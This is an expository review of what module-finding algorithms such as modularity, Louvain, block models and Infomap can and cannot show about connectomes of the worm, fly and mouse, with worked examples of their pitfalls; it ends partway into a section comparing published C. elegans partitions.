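# What the modules in connectomes have and have not explained about nervous systems

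## Wiring diagrams, modules and what counts as explaining a nervous system

A connectome is a map of the connections in all or part of a nervous system. The most detailed kind records individual neurons and the contacts between them, while coarser kinds record only which brain areas send fibres to which others. John White and colleagues published the first complete map of the detailed kind in 1986, for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), another twenty-six years passed before more powerful computers and other advances made new studies of this sort possible. Since then the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has become the main subject, first as a larva and then as an adult.

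Nobody can read a list of millions of connections by eye, so researchers often use an algorithm to divide the neurons into modules based on how they connect. Most often, a module is a group of neurons that connect more densely with each other than with the rest. Researchers hope that a module will turn out to be a working part of the animal, like the fuel pump in an engine. But algorithms find modules in almost any network, including random ones, so finding them is only weak evidence that they are working parts.

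### Neurons and synapses

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. A textbook mammalian neuron receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends them down a long fibre called the axon. The axon usually connects to another neuron at a chemical synapse, where the sending cell releases molecules called neurotransmitters into a narrow gap and receptors on the receiving cell respond to them. Some neurotransmitters make the receiving cell more likely to become active (excitation) and others make it less likely (inhibition). Signals cross a chemical synapse in one direction. A gap junction, or electrical synapse, is a channel that joins the insides of two cells, so current passes directly between them, usually in both directions.

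Insect neurons only loosely match the textbook neuron. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues report in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* that one release site in a fly usually faces several receiving neurons, most branches carry both inputs and outputs, and the cell body sits off to one side with no synapses on it.

### Two ways to map the connections

The gap at a synapse is about 10 to 20 nanometres wide, too narrow for an ordinary light microscope to resolve, so neuron-level maps come from electron microscopes. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a female fly in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They cut the tissue into 7,010 thin sections, photographed each one and stacked the pictures into a three-dimensional volume. Machine-learning programs then traced the outline of every cell through the stack.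 The programs sometimes split one neuron in two or fused two into one, and 155 proofreaders spent about three and a half years correcting these errors. Two other programs located the synapses, but they missed roughly a fifth of the synapses in a test sample, and about one in eight of the ones they reported was false.

Area-level maps of mammalian brains mostly come from tracers. An experimenter injects a dye or a harmless virus into one area, waits while the neurons there carry it along their axons, then slices the brain to see where it went. Each injection reveals the outputs of one spot in one animal. *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (Betzel, Seguin and Puxeddu, 2025) points out that a map of the whole brain is therefore a composite of many animals. An electron-microscope map comes from a single animal, so it records that animal's peculiarities but can't show how typical they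 are.

A path also means different things in the two kinds of map. If tracers show that area A projects to area B and that B projects to C, signals still may not be able to go from A to C in two steps, because the neurons in B that receive from A may not be the ones that project to C. Tracer data cannot show whether they are. In a neuron-level map, each step is a synapse between two identified cells. Betzel and colleagues argue for this reason that network analysis works best at the level of neurons, and they seem right on this point.

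### From wiring diagram to graph

A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between them. In a neuron-level map, each node is a neuron, and $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses that neuron $i$ makes onto neuron $j$. If neuron 1 makes twelve synapses onto neuron 2 and receives none back, then $A_{12}=12$ and $A_{21}=0$. Module-finding algorithms work on the table of all these numbers, called the adjacency matrix.

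Building that table requires decisions, and the worm's nervous system is small enough to follow them by hand. Much of the literature starts from one data set, which Lav Varshney and colleagues published in 2011 in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. Of the worm's 302 neurons, 279 belong to its main network. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* counts 2,194 one-way chemical connections among them and 514 pairs with gap junctions. Because gap junctions work in both directions, *Flow-Based Network Analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* enters each pair twice, as 1,028 one-way edges. Of these, 232 coincide with chemical connections, so the total is 2,194 + 1,028 − 232 = 2,990 edges. This graph keeps the synapse counts but merges two physically different kinds of contact. *Functional complexity emerging from anatomical constraints in the brain*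 also merges them but discards the counts. It treats two neurons as connected if they share at least one contact of either kind, so a pair with one synapse weighs as much as a pair with dozens.

In the fly, the main decision is how many synapses two neurons must share to count as connected. Automatic detection produces spurious synapses, so Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, set the threshold at five. That leaves about 2.7 million connections among 134,181 neurons and drops some 5,000 neurons from the graph. A decent argument for cutting weak connections comes from Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), who compared the two halves of a fly larva's brain in *The connectome of an insect brain*. More than 80% of connections with five or more synapses had a counterpart on the other side, while most connections with one or two synapses had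 none. Winding and colleagues could not tell whether the mismatches were reconstruction errors or real differences between the two sides, and they caution that weak connections may matter.

Even treating each neuron as one node is open to question. Parts of some large fly neurons work semi-independently, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that these parts should perhaps be the nodes instead. The best-connected cell in their map, a visual neuron called CT1, has 6,399 downstream partners, but each node would have far fewer if CT1 were split into many.

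### What the graph leaves out

Synapse counts do not show whether the synapses excite or inhibit. Scheffer and colleagues found no obvious difference between the two kinds in their images. Dorkenwald and colleagues used a program to predict each neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses, then assumed that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. They also assumed that each neuron releases only one of these transmitters, although they knew of exceptions. In the worm, researchers commonly treat 26 neurons that release GABA as the inhibitory ones, with little direct electrical evidence.

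More synapses probably mean a stronger effect, other things being equal, but they often aren't. In their review *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights. Learning can also change a synapse's strength, and a connectome records only one moment.

A wiring diagram does not show delays, how long a neuron stays active after an input, or whether it is active without any input. *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Boyden and colleagues, 2023) quotes the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote that without such knowledge one could not get from the wiring to the dynamics "of even two neurons".

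*Molecules outside synapses.* Neurons also release molecules that drift to cells the neurons do not touch. Two important classes are the monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, and the neuropeptides, which are short protein-like chains. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) used gene-expression data to infer probable routes for these signals in the worm, by matching neurons that make a given molecule with neurons that carry a receptor for it. These routes lie mostly outside the synaptic map. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* has since mapped the peptide routes as a network.

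The large fly maps omit gap junctions too, because the images are too coarse to detect them reliably. The worm's map has them, so worm and fly graphs differ in the kinds of connection they include as well as in size.

### The data sets

These are the neuron-level maps on which most of the later evidence rests.

| Nervous system | Year | Neurons | Connections | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986, revised 2011 | 302 | 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions | *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* |
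| Adult fly, about half the central brain ("hemibrain") | 2020 | about 25,000 | about 20 million synapses | Scheffer and colleagues |
| Fly larva, brain | 2023 | 3,016 | about 548,000 synapses | Winding and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million synapses | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Mouse, about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | 84,035 separately traced | 524 million synapses | Bae and colleagues |
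| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | about 160,000 expected, 155,916 traced | of the order of 100 million synapses | Bates and colleagues |
| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2025 preprint, 2026 in *Cell* | 166,691 | 124 million synapses | Berg and colleagues; UKRI |

The last two columns need some care because a synapse is useful for a graph only if both of its ends belong to identified neurons, and usually one end is a loose twig not attached to any neuron. In the female brain, software detected about 130 million synapses, of which 54.5 million have an identified neuron at both ends. For the male, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, report 312 million detected receiving sites and a known neuron at both ends for 40% of them. This agrees with the figure of 124 million that UKRI, the British research funder, gives in its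 announcement, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. In the female brain-and-cord data, only 18% of synapses have an identified cell at both ends. A reader can learn little about sex differences by comparing the raw totals for the female brain and the male, because the male volume includes the nerve cord and was made with a different microscope and different software.

The mouse data, by contrast, are a very large sample of cortical wiring that nobody can yet treat as a closed circuit. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse as it watched videos, then imaged the same tissue with electron microscopes. Axons are the hardest part to trace, and proofreaders had worked on the axons of only 1,433 neurons by the time of publication. Many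 axons also enter or leave the imaged block of tissue.

### Why people expected modules

The best-known general argument is Herbert Simon's, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, imagined two watchmakers who build watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only a little work each time, while the other has to start the watch again. Simon reasoned that evolution would favour systems made of stable parts for much the same reason. He called such systems nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within a part are much stronger than interactions between parts, so each part behaves almost independently over short times. A second argument is that placing connected neurons close together and keeping most axons short saves space and energy, which tends to produce dense local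 clusters. A third is that a circuit devoted to one function, such as feeding, escape or keeping track of time, can change or fail without disrupting circuits for other functions.

These arguments do not predict the same modules. Saving wire would produce clusters of neighbours whether or not they share a job. It cannot be the only pressure, since nervous systems also use extra wire on long connections that shorten processing paths, as the title of *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* indicates. *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* accordingly weighs saving wire against processing efficiency. Simon's argument is about how strongly parts affect each other over time, and a synapse count is only a rough guide to that. Two dense clusters joined by a few very effective synapses may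 look separate in the graph but behave as one unit.

### Four standards

Haspel and colleagues set a demanding test for understanding a nervous system. A working model should reproduce the animal's behaviour under a range of conditions, stimuli and disturbances, and researchers should then be able to interpret the model in terms such as memory or decision-making. A division into modules is much more modest than a working model, so it would be unfair to judge it by that test alone. Four standards, each harder to meet than the last, allow for partial success. They can be illustrated with an imaginary swimming larva that has forty neurons and steers towards light.

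The lowest standard is that the modules match anatomical groups that biologists already recognise, such as brain regions or cell types. For example, an algorithm given only the wiring returns a module of the same twelve neurons that anatomists had long called the larva's visual centre. This is a useful check on the method, but it can be easy to pass because neurons in the same region lie close together and so have more chances to connect. The mismatches may be more interesting, and Betzel and colleagues want researchers to use them to generate new hypotheses.

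The next step is to compare the modules with recorded activity, which the algorithm did not use. When a lamp flashes, the twelve neurons become active together and the other twenty-eight do not. Correlated activity, which neuroscientists call functional connectivity, can still mislead, because the activity of two neurons with a common input will rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.

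The third standard, intervention, requires the modules to predict what happens when an experimenter stimulates or silences particular neurons. For example, a researcher might predict from the modules alone that silencing the one neuron between the visual centre and the muscles will stop the larva steering but leave its feeding intact, and an experiment might confirm this. A fair test also compares that prediction with one made from a plain list of the neuron's direct connections, because the modules add nothing if the two predictions are the same. Researchers also need to settle the partition before they see the result, since a partition adjusted afterwards has not predicted it.

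The highest standard is mechanism, an account of how the neurons produce the behaviour. In the larva, each eye drives the muscle on its own side, so the head swings towards the brighter side until both eyes receive equal light. A larva with one eye covered therefore swims in circles. Such an account does not need to involve modules, and the twelve-neuron visual centre plays no part in this one. A complete wiring diagram can still fall far short of this standard. Nearly four decades after White's map of the worm, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour remained incompletely described.

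## How modules are found in a wiring diagram and where the methods mislead

Algorithms find the modules in a wiring diagram, and different algorithms often find different modules in the same wiring. Network scientists call a module a community and a division of all the nodes into modules a partition. Thirty nodes can be partitioned in about 8 × 10²³ ways, so a method needs a way to score partitions and a way to search for one that scores well. Researchers have not agreed on either. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call community detection ill-defined because the field has no common definition of a community and no common procedure for checking results.

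### The modularity score

The most widely used score is modularity, written $Q$. It compares the number of edges inside each module with the number that chance would put there. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, add up this comparison over all the modules:

$$Q=\sum_{s}\left(\frac{l_s}{L}-\frac{d_s^2}{4L^2}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the number of edges in the whole network and $l_s$ is the number of edges inside module $s$. A node's degree is the number of edges attached to it, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees in module $s$. The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the module, and the second is the share expected by chance. If we cut every edge in the middle and rejoin the $2L$ loose ends at random, any one end belongs to module $s$ with probability $d_s/2L$, so both ends of a new edge do with probability $(d_s/2L)^2$, which is $d_s^2/4L^2$.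 A null model is a randomised network that keeps some features of the original and scrambles the rest. This one keeps every node's degree.

Take two triangles joined by one edge. The network has seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside it, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so $d_s=7$. With the triangles as modules,

$$Q=2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right]=\frac{6}{7}-\frac{1}{2}=0.357.$$

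Moving one of the two middle nodes into the other triangle's module lowers $Q$ to 0.122, and putting all six nodes in one module gives 0.

The connections in a connectome have directions and synapse counts, which analysts usually simplify before they compute $Q$. In *Hierarchical Modular Structure of the Drosophila Connectome*, Kunin, Guo and colleagues (2023) add up the synapses in both directions between each pair of fly neurons. In *Stochastic Blockmodeling of the Modules and Core of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*, Pavlovic, Vértes and colleagues (2014) record only whether two worm neurons connect.

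### Searching for a high score

Finding the partition with the highest possible $Q$ is computationally hard, so researchers use shortcuts. Two are especially common.

The spectral algorithm, which Newman (2006) set out in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, starts from a table with one row and one column per node. The entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is

$$B_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2L},$$

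the actual number of edges between them minus the number expected by chance, where $k_i$ is the degree of node $i$. The algorithm computes the table's leading eigenvector. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per node, that multiplication by the table only stretches or shrinks (or flips in sign), and the leading one has the largest stretch factor, or eigenvalue. Nodes with positive numbers go into one group and the rest into the other. For the two triangles the list is roughly 0.44, 0.44, 0.33, −0.33, −0.44, −0.44, so the signs separate the triangles. The middle nodes have the smallest numbers, and Newman interprets the size of a number as how strongly a node belongs to its group.

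The algorithm then tries to split each group again, using a corrected table so that any gain in $Q$ is still calculated for the whole network. It leaves a group intact if no split would raise $Q$. Splitting either triangle would not raise $Q$, so the algorithm stops after one division. If the original table has no positive eigenvalue, the algorithm does not divide the network.

*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) describes the Louvain method, which instead starts with every node as its own module. It moves each node in turn into whichever neighbouring module raises $Q$ most, or leaves it in place if no move would raise $Q$. In a triangle, an outer node joins the other outer node, which raises $Q$ by 0.102, rather than the middle node, which would raise it by only 0.082. The middle node then joins both, raising $Q$ by 0.163. The rounds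 continue until no single move raises $Q$. The method then shrinks each module to a single node, adds up the edges between modules, and repeats the whole process on the smaller network. In the two-triangle example it stops there, because merging the triangles would lower $Q$ from 0.357 to 0.

Louvain is so fast that Blondel and colleagues used it to divide a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. Fifteen years later, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) still count it among the most popular methods. But its output depends on the order in which it visits the nodes. Although Blondel and colleagues saw little effect of the order on $Q$, two partitions with nearly the same $Q$ can have quite different modules. Heuristics like Louvain rarely return the best partition or anything similar to it, according to *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely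 Return an Optimal Partition* (2023).

### Block models and random walks

Maximising $Q$ can only produce dense clusters, but a stochastic block model can also find other patterns. It sorts the nodes into groups and gives every pair of groups its own connection probability, so nodes belong together when they have the same chances of connecting to each group. An animal's touch sensors might form one group because they all send signals to the same few neurons, even if no sensor connects to another.

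Suppose that between groups $r$ and $s$ there are $n_{rs}$ possible edges and $m_{rs}$ actual ones. The best-fitting probability is $p_{rs}=m_{rs}/n_{rs}$, and the fit of the whole model is the log-likelihood

$$\sum_{r\le s}\left[m_{rs}\ln p_{rs}+(n_{rs}-m_{rs})\ln(1-p_{rs})\right].$$

More groups generally improve the fit. With every node in its own group the fit is perfect, and useless. The method therefore needs a penalty for extra groups. Pavlovic and colleagues use a criterion that, for $K$ groups and $n$ nodes, subtracts

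$$\frac{K(K+1)}{4}\ln\frac{n(n-1)}{2}+\frac{K-1}{2}\ln n.$$

The first part of the penalty is for the connection probabilities, and the rest is for the group sizes. For the 279 neurons in the worm network, the penalty is about 61 for four groups and 260 for nine, so the method prefers nine groups to four only if they improve the log-likelihood by at least 199. The improvement was large enough, and the method chose nine groups, whereas Louvain and the spectral algorithm found four or five.

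Other block-model programs make a similar trade-off by counting bits. They add the bits needed to describe the groups and their connection rates to the bits needed to list the edges once the groups are known, then choose the partition with the smallest total, called the minimum description length. In a random network, describing several groups takes more bits than it saves, so the shortest description has just one group. Many programs also use a degree-corrected model, which lets nodes in the same group have very different numbers of connections. Without that correction, a block model often separates well-connected nodes from poorly connected ones.

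Infomap, which Martin Rosvall and Carl Bergstrom introduced in 2008, finds modules from the flow through a network, which it models as a walker following edges at random. A code records every step of the walk. The code can reuse short names for nodes in different modules, much as different towns can each have a Station Road, but it must then also record every move between modules. Infomap looks for the partition that gives the shortest record, which tends to have modules that the walker seldom leaves. A block model compresses the network itself rather than a walk on it.

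*Different approaches to community detection* (Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues, 2017) recommends choosing a method by purpose, because methods can be mathematically similar even when researchers want modules for different reasons. That is sensible advice, but connectome papers often use modularity, $Q$, without saying why dense clusters are the pattern that matters.

### The resolution limit

$Q$ has a defect that is easiest to see by asking when merging two modules raises it. If $l_{12}$ edges run between modules 1 and 2, the formula gives a gain exactly when

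$$l_{12}>\frac{d_1d_2}{2L}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of edges expected by chance between the two modules, and it shrinks as the network grows. In a large enough network, it falls below one for two small modules, and then a single edge between them is enough to merge them.

Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrate this with a ring of thirty cliques. A clique is a group in which every node connects to every other, and each of theirs has five nodes and ten edges. One edge joins each clique to the next, so the network has 330 edges and each clique has a total degree of 22. With each clique as its own module,

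$$Q=1-\frac{2}{22}-\frac{1}{30}=0.876,$$

and with neighbouring cliques merged in pairs,

$$Q=1-\frac{1}{22}-\frac{2}{30}=0.888.$$

The merged partition scores higher, although the thirty cliques are about as clear as modules can be. Neighbouring cliques are joined by one edge, which is more than the 22 × 22 / 660 = 0.73 expected by chance. In a ring of twenty cliques, the expected number would be 1.1, and the cliques would stay separate. So whether two cliques count as one module depends on how many cliques there are elsewhere on the ring.

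Suppose two equal modules share one edge, and each has one edge to the rest of the network. Maximizing modularity merges them when each has fewer than $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal edges, where $L$ is the number of edges in the whole network. The limit is higher for modules with more outside connections, up to a quarter of all the edges in the network. For the 2.7 million connections in Dorkenwald and colleagues' map of the adult fly brain, ignoring direction, $\sqrt{L/2}$ is about 1,160. A group of 48 neurons would fall below that even if every pair were connected.

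In the ring of thirty cliques, Louvain's first pass finds each clique and its second pass merges them. Blondel and colleagues therefore suggest that the intermediate partitions may be meaningful too, though this helps only if researchers examine them.

### Near-ties between different partitions

There are 1,860,498 ways to merge neighbouring cliques in the ring into separate pairs, counting those that leave some or all cliques single, and every one of these partitions has a $Q$ between 0.876 and 0.888. The two that tie for the highest score have no modules in common. One joins clique 1 to clique 2, clique 3 to clique 4 and so on, and the other joins 2 to 3, 4 to 5 and, at the end, 30 to 1.

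To say how far two partitions agree, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index is the share of node pairs that both partitions treat alike, either by putting the two nodes together or by keeping them apart. For the two best pairings of the ring it is 0.93, which sounds like close agreement. Most of that comes from pairs that would lie apart in any partition with fifteen modules. The adjusted index removes the agreement expected by chance:

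$$\text{ARI}=\frac{N_{AB}-E}{\tfrac12(N_A+N_B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{N_AN_B}{N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of node pairs, $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of pairs that share a module in partitions A and B, and $N_{AB}$ is the number that share a module in both. On the ring these are 11,175, 675, 675 and 300, so the index is 0.41. The index is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

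Benjamin Good and colleagues argued in 2010 that such near-ties are normal for modularity and not a quirk of artificial rings. Zhang and Moore (2014), in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies*, warn that maximising $Q$ can produce many partitions that have almost the same score but correlate poorly. The single best partition reported in a paper may therefore be one of a great many with similar scores.

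### Modules in noise, and modules too faint to find

Fortunato and Barthélemy caution that $Q$ is meaningful only when compared with its value for a comparable random network, though they also mention a common rule of thumb that $Q$ above 0.3 or 0.4 clearly indicates modules. The comparison matters more than the rule, because Zhang and Moore reached $Q=0.391$ by searching for the best partition of a random network without modules. They also show a network with modules whose true partition scores lower than that. Roger Guimerà and colleagues had already described high modularity in random networks in 2004. It arises because the search chooses among an enormous number of partitions, some of which happen to follow the accidental clumps in any random network.

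Sparse networks can also have real modules that no method can recover. Onuchin, Chernizova and colleagues (2022), in *Communities in C.elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks*, use a known threshold for this. For $k$ equal modules in a network where nodes have $c$ edges on average, a method can recover them only if

$$c_{in}-c_{out}>k\sqrt{c}.$$

Here $c_{in}$ is the number of edges a node would have if it connected to the whole network as readily as it does to its own module, and $c_{out}$ is the number it would have if it connected to the whole network as readily as it does to other modules. If nodes average nine edges and there are four modules, more than half of a node's edges must stay inside its module, compared with a quarter by chance.

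Ordinary spectral methods fail before they reach this limit, because in sparse networks their leading eigenvectors pick out highly connected nodes (hubs) instead of modules. Onuchin and colleagues avoid this by using a random walk that cannot step straight back to the node it just left. They conclude that the older worm data can support seven modules and the denser newer data ten. Both numbers are probably too high, because the team estimated $c_{in}$ and $c_{out}$ from clusters that their algorithm had found, and any search for clusters favours ones that look dense.

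### What counts as chance

$Q$ compares a network with random networks that have the same degrees. Arthur (2026), in *Community Detection with the Canonical Ensemble*, objects that the usual formula for the expected number of edges between two nodes in these random networks, $k_ik_j/2L$, is accurate only while no node's degree exceeds the square root of the number of nodes. In Dorkenwald and colleagues' fly-brain graph that limit is 366, far below the 6,399 downstream partners of the visual neuron CT1. The formula predicts 1.2 edges between CT1 and a neuron with a thousand partners, which is impossible in a graph that records only whether two neurons connect.

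Distance is a bigger problem for brains, because under a null model that preserves only degrees, clusters of neighbouring neurons count as unexpected even where saving wire would account for them. Arthur describes a stricter null model that also preserves the number of connections at each distance. To test it, Arthur generated networks of two modules with thirty nodes each, in which two nodes connected with probability 0.5 inside a module and 0.025 across modules, and gave each node a position on a plane. The connection probabilities were the same wherever the modules lay, but the test detected the modules only when they overlapped in space. When they lay in separate places, distance alone predicted two clusters.

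A negative result against this null means that distance is enough to account for the clusters. The clusters may still be useful to the animal, because a brain region can be both compact and a working part. A module that survives the test is more interesting because it needs some explanation other than short wires. Arthur also cites a network that Paul Expert and colleagues analysed in 2011, whose modules followed geography under the degree-preserving null and language under a spatial one.

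### Describing a network and explaining how it arose

Peixoto (2021), in *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection in networks*, separates two aims that people often confuse: describing a network conveniently and inferring how it arose. Newman gives an example of the first, dividing tasks among a computer's processors so that they exchange little data. Such a division can be useful even if the pattern of tasks is random. An example of the second is inferring that neurons in the same module followed the same wiring rule. Peixoto suggests asking whether the conclusion would change if the network turned out to be completely random. If it would, the analyst needs an inferential method, and Peixoto counts block models among these but not modularity or Infomap.

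By that test, most of the claims neuroscientists want to make about modules need inference. Someone who calls a module a working part of the brain would surely withdraw the claim if they learned that the same algorithm finds equally good modules in scrambled wiring. But a fitted block model gives the most plausible groups assuming that a block model generated the wiring, and nervous systems grow by cell division, migration and chemical guidance. Knowing the wiring rule is also not enough to tell what the neurons do.

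Researchers often check modules against known labels, such as brain regions or cell types. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) argue in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that this cannot validate a partition or an algorithm. Different processes, each with its own true groups, can generate the same network, so the network alone does not determine the groups. The labels also need not be the groups that shaped the wiring. When modules and labels disagree, people usually assume the algorithm did badly, but there are three other possible explanations: the labels have nothing to do with the wiring, the labels and modules reflect different aspects of it, or the network has no detectable modules.

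The standard test case for methods that find modules is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. The methods differ a good deal in how they divide the club.

| Method | Result for the karate club | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral algorithm, first split | The two factions, exactly | Newman |
| Louvain | Four modules | Blondel and colleagues |
| Block model with two groups | Leaders and followers fit best, and the factions are a separate, lower peak | Peel and colleagues |
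| Degree-corrected block model, shortest description | One group, so no modules | Arthur |
| Test against networks with the same degrees | Two modules, with none as strong in 1,000 random networks | Arthur |

The spectral algorithm's result matches the factions best. But Peel and colleagues point out that if Wayne Zachary, the anthropologist who studied the club, had recorded its officers instead of who joined which faction, the leaders-and-followers result might have looked correct, with the network unchanged. The faction labels are also an imperfect record of loyalty, since one member who backed the president joined the instructor's side to avoid starting again as a novice two weeks before a black-belt exam.

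The same difficulty arises in the fly. Betzel and colleagues show one module whose neurons all have the same expert label and another whose neurons have different labels, all broadly related to taste. We can't tell from the labels whether the mixed module is an error or a circuit that crosses the experts' categories.

Peel and colleagues do think labels are useful as evidence about the wiring. Their test uses the labels as the groups of a block model, measures how well that model describes the network, and compares the result with the same labels shuffled among the nodes. A good result shows that the labels and the wiring are related, but not that an algorithm has found the true modules. Peel and colleagues also prove that, averaged over all possible networks and groupings, every method does equally well. I would give this theorem little weight for brains, because the average includes every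 arbitrary pairing of a network with a grouping, and brains are a much narrower class.

The theorem rules out a method that is best for every network, so *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) compared sixteen methods to see where each finds too many groups and where it finds too few.

### How far the remedies go

A common way to handle near-ties between partitions is to run the search many times and keep the groupings that the runs agree on, called a consensus partition. This works well on the ring of cliques, because the five nodes of a clique stay together in all the near-best partitions, while neighbouring cliques pair up in only some. Kunin and colleagues used this approach on the fly half-brain, starting from about 100 partitions and working towards a consensus. They then repeated the whole search 100 times, and pairs of neurons that always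 or never shared a module outnumbered the inconsistent pairs by orders of magnitude. Removing low-confidence synapses changed the results little.

This is good evidence that the search is stable, but runs can easily agree on which pairs of nodes are never together, as the Rand index of 0.93 on the ring illustrates. Repetition also cannot expose an error that every run shares. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a network with two cliques of twenty nodes and two of five, where the partition with the highest $Q$ merges the two small cliques, so every successful search would merge them too.

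Analysts usually address the resolution limit by multiplying the chance term in $Q$ by a number $\gamma$, with higher values giving smaller modules. On the ring, any $\gamma$ above 1.36 stops neighbouring cliques from merging. But Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that adjusting $\gamma$ does not solve the problem in realistic networks, whose modules differ in size. Maximizing modularity tends both to merge small modules and to split large ones, and it seems basically impossible to avoid both at once.

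Kunin and colleagues instead adjust the scale by multiplying each module's contribution to $Q$ by its density (the share of possible edges that exist) raised to a power $\chi$. On the ring, a five-node clique has density 1 and a merged pair has 0.47, so a $\chi$ of 0.02 is enough to favour the separate cliques. In the fly, varying $\chi$ gave modules ranging from thousands of neurons down to a few. No value of $\chi$ is the correct one, so the modules at each scale need their own evidence.

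Using model selection to set the number of groups in a block model deals better with noise, but the groups can still be hard to interpret. For a network of links between American political blogs, Arthur reports that the shortest description has 19 groups, although the obvious division is into left and right. Arthur then generated a random network that preserved only the two strongest patterns in the blog data, and the same method found 15 groups in it. Arthur considers these most likely spurious, but the random network may contain a gradual pattern, which a block model can only describe by cutting it into steps. Either way, the results don't show that there are 15 or 19 kinds of blog.

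Arthur's own proposal is to state a hypothesis and test it. The analyst picks a null model and a pattern, for example two dense groups with few edges between them, plus a place for nodes that belong to neither. For groups $a$ and $b$ the score is

$$Z_{ab}=\frac{S_{ab}-T_{ab}}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{ab}}},$$

the observed number of edges minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation under the null model. A program finds the partition that fits the pattern best, generates many random networks from the null, and runs the same search on each of them. The p-value is the share of random networks that score at least as high. Because the random networks go through the search too, the accidental clumps that inflate $Q$ no longer give the real network an unfair advantage.

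Peixoto has objected that such tests almost always come out significant and offer little insight. For example, a random network with one small clique added does differ from chance, but a search for high $Q$ will also divide the random remainder into modules, and a significant result for the whole partition would seem to validate them all. Arthur tested this case on thirty nodes, using a pattern of one dense group plus unassigned nodes, and the method found the clique and left the other nodes unassigned. The karate club network passed the test for two dense groups but failed it for other patterns, so the test does not always come out significant.

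The answer is fair, but it depends on the analyst having thought of the right pattern beforehand. The running time grows with the square of the number of nodes, and Arthur considers the method practical for networks of roughly a hundred to a thousand nodes, which includes the worm's but not the adult fly brain's.

### A checklist for any reported module

- Find out what an edge is: how many synapses it takes, whether it has a weight and a direction, and whether gap junctions count.
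- Check which pattern the method can find. Modularity returns only dense clusters, while a block model can also group neurons that share partners without connecting to each other.
- Compare the reported $Q$ with the value that the same search reaches in randomised networks, and see whether those networks preserve distances as well as degrees.
- Look for repeated runs, other settings and other algorithms, with an adjusted Rand index between the results. A module that appears in only one of them needs separate evidence.
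- For small modules, work out $\sqrt{L/2}$. If a module has fewer internal edges than that, the method could have merged it with a neighbour, and a larger module may be several merged ones.
- When the modules match anatomical labels, see whether shuffled labels match less well, and whether neurons that merely lie close together would produce the same match.
- Check whether the researchers fixed the partition before they looked at the activity or behaviour that it is supposed to explain.

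## The worm's wiring: one network, many partitions

Several research groups have partitioned the wiring of *C. elegans*, mostly from the same data, so comparing their results can show how much the modules depend on the method. The comparison is easy because every neuron has a name. AVAL and AVAR, for example, are the left and right members of a class called AVA. The worm also has one division that any method ought to find. WormAtlas' *Nervous System*, part of an online anatomical atlas, describes 20 neurons in the pharynx, the muscular tube that pumps in food, as a nervous system of their own. A single pair of neurons, RIP, links them to the other 282.

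### The published partitions

Pan, Sinha and Chatterjee (2009), in *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system*, left out the pharynx and three neurons without connections, leaving 279 neurons. They counted both synapses and gap junctions, kept the directions, and found six modules with the spectral algorithm. Sohn, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Cluster Analysis Reveals the Systemic Organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*, used much the same graph but required the left and right neurons of each pair to share a module. Pavlovic and colleagues compared three methods on a simpler graph without weights or directions. Emmons used newer data that include the muscles and the pharynx, and weighted each connection by the size of its synapses.

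| Study | Nodes | Edges | Method | Modules | Q | Q in randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 279 neurons | Both kinds, weighted | Spectral | 6 | 0.491 | 0.258 |
| Pan and colleagues | 279 neurons | Both kinds, weighted | A second algorithm | 3 | 0.434 | – |
| Pan and colleagues | 279 neurons | Both kinds, unweighted | Spectral | 3 | 0.378 | 0.156 |
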